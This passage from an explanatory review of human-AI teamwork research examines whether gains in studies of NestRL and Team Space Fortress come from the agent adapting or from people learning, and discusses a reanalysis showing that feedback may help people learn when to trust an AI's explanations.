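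Most of the benefit probably came from remembering the partner. There are three types of partner, so a random first choice would be right a third of the time. An agent that guessed in the first episode and remembered the answer for the other four would be right in 87% of episodes ((1/3 + 4) / 5). This matches the observed figure, but the match could be a coincidence. A breakdown by episode would show whether it is.

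GPT-6.1's success rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth. Its partners also responded to what had happened earlier in the round, but they couldn't learn to make any other salads, so the model must have done at least some of the learning.

### NestRL with human partners

Biswas and colleagues then tested NestRL with 25 people recruited online, in the easier kitchen where both players can make every salad. After some practice, each person played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, an earlier agent trained with fixed partners. Each episode lasted 40 seconds, and people earned a bonus for each round in which the team delivered all five salads.

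Teams succeeded in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, and the slopes differed significantly (p = 0.008). People rated NestRL's adaptiveness at 4.42 and PACE's at 2.56 on a 7-point scale, and felt less rushed with NestRL.

These results show fairly clearly that NestRL was the better partner. Biswas and colleagues also interpret the rise within rounds as the agent adapting to the person, which is harder to establish. The agent had learned to choose first, and with simulated partners it committed to a single salad in 89% of episodes. A person could soon learn to watch what it picks up and follow. Even with an agent that always made the same salad, someone who guessed in the first episode and then remembered would go from 33% success to 100% and average 87%, the same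 as if the agent had done the remembering. PACE's flat results could then mean that its behaviour was harder for people to learn.

The ratings don't establish whether the agent adapted, because people can't see how it would have played with someone else. The recorded actions could help. When the two players started different salads in one episode, researchers could check which of them changed in the next. Biswas and colleagues analysed who led and who followed in games between AI agents, but they don't report this for the games with people. They could also have included an agent that picked one salad at the start of each round and never changed it. If people had improved just as quickly with that agent, the rise with NestRL would be poor evidence that NestRL adapted.

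Comparing the two rounds with each agent would be another check. According to the instructions, every round had a different partner, but people met each agent twice. If NestRL began its second round with no memory of the first, any improvement at the start of that round must have come from the person. Biswas and colleagues combine the two rounds in their published success rates, so readers can't make this comparison.

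### Separating the two kinds of learning

Researchers can stop one partner from learning, or replace one partner and see what the other has kept. If they freeze the agent partway through, it keeps what it has learned about the person but learns nothing more, so any further improvement must come from the person.

Replacing partners can divide up the improvement that has already happened. Suppose a team's score rises from 10 to 18 with practice, and researchers then test these combinations:

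| Person | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 10 |
| Practised | New | 14 |
| New | Practised with someone else | 11 |
| Practised | Practised with someone else | 15 |
| Practised | Practised with this person | 18 |

The person's learning adds 4 points with a fresh agent. The agent has also learned something that helps with any partner, which adds 1 point with a new person. Together these raise the score from 10 to 15, which is what a practised person and a practised agent score if they haven't practised together. The other 3 points appear only when they have. A researcher who saw only the rise from 10 to 18 might have credited the agent with all 8 points.

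Even the last 3 points may not all be due to the agent, because the person may have learned how this particular copy behaves. The fourth and fifth rows work like the swapped and matched pairings described earlier, except that practice replaces the written profile. Researchers also need to run more than a round or two of each combination, because a practised person may do badly at first with a fresh agent out of habits from the old partnership, just as Bob was slow to follow Alice to a new lever.

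In *Individual adaptation in teamwork*, Li, Hughes and colleagues (2020) studied human teams playing Team Space Fortress, the spaceship game described earlier. Each group had two baits and two shooters, who swapped partners halfway through. Team scores depended on the players' individual skill and, in some groups, on who played with whom. Better individual players did not always make a better team after the swap. Outsiders also judged how similar recordings of the games were. Players who changed their style most with a new partner tended to be in better teams, though this may be because better players find it easier to change style.

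This design has a weakness if the partners change only once. Call the baits A and B and the shooters C and D. In the first half A plays with C and B with D, and in the second half A plays with D and B with C. The usual measure of fit is

(A with C + B with D) − (A with D + B with C)

But this measure is also the total for the first half minus the total for the second. If every team improves by 2 points with practice, the measure will be −4 even if nobody suits one partner better than another. Researchers can compare many groups, since practice should affect them all in roughly the same way, or they can bring back the original pairs for a third period. If people improve steadily, the average of the first and third periods will be a fair comparison for the second.

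### Evidence on who learns faster

The two control groups in Li and colleagues' later experiment with AI partners help separate the two kinds of learning. People who kept the same fixed agent could get used to it, while those whose agent changed every game could improve at the game but had little chance to learn about any one partner. The difference between the groups therefore estimates the value of getting to know a partner that never adapts.

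When people played the bait, scores rose at a similar rate with the adaptive agent, the fixed agent and the changing agents, so most of the rise came from people getting better at the game. If Li and colleagues had tested only the adaptive agent, the rise would have looked like successful adaptation.

When people played the shooter, the adaptive agent did better than the fixed one only for the first few games, until people got used to the fixed one. Li and colleagues conclude that human adaptation contributed about as much as the agent's, and that people can learn to compensate even for a poorly matched partner. The scores fit this conclusion, but there were only 42 shooters across the three groups. They also report no direct test of the difference between the fixed and changing agents, and their estimate of human adaptation depends on that difference.

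If they are right, the gain from an adaptive agent may be large in the first few games and then disappear, so the result depends on when researchers measure it. An agent that saves people a few awkward games can still be valuable when partners change often, but it matters less in a partnership that lasts for months.

### What people learn from feedback

People can only learn when to trust an AI if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give them no chance to do so. They reanalyzed the 74 studies behind the 2024 finding that human-AI combinations usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 studies told participants the correct answer after each decision.

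Berger and colleagues compared results with and without this feedback. They measured synergy as the combination's performance minus that of the better partner alone, in standard deviations. The estimates, with 95% intervals, were:

| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Only those where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

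When the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, and the difference between the two conditions was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reason is that explanations make an AI more convincing whether or not it is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

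The evidence is tentative. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero, and the estimate for feedback with explanations is based on 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other features coded in the original analysis separately, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely, but an experiment would be much more convincing.

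Average scores can also hide learning, because they combine people's first decisions with their last. Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data for three studies. In those studies, people came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals about its performance.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to chatbots. Stefan Herzog, who co-led the reanalysis, suggests in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that chatbots could give people personalised explanations and feedback. But he warns that a chatbot's answers can be wrong, so people still need an independent way to learn what is correct. He also warns that people may lose skills if they hand over too much of the thinking.

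The reanalysis concerns what people learn about an AI, but it also matters for measuring what the AI learns about them. If people need time and feedback to learn to work with a fixed agent, a short study without feedback will underestimate that agent and may exaggerate the gain from an adaptive one. A longer study could also reduce the adaptive agent's measured advantage because people may find it harder to learn to work with an agent that keeps changing.
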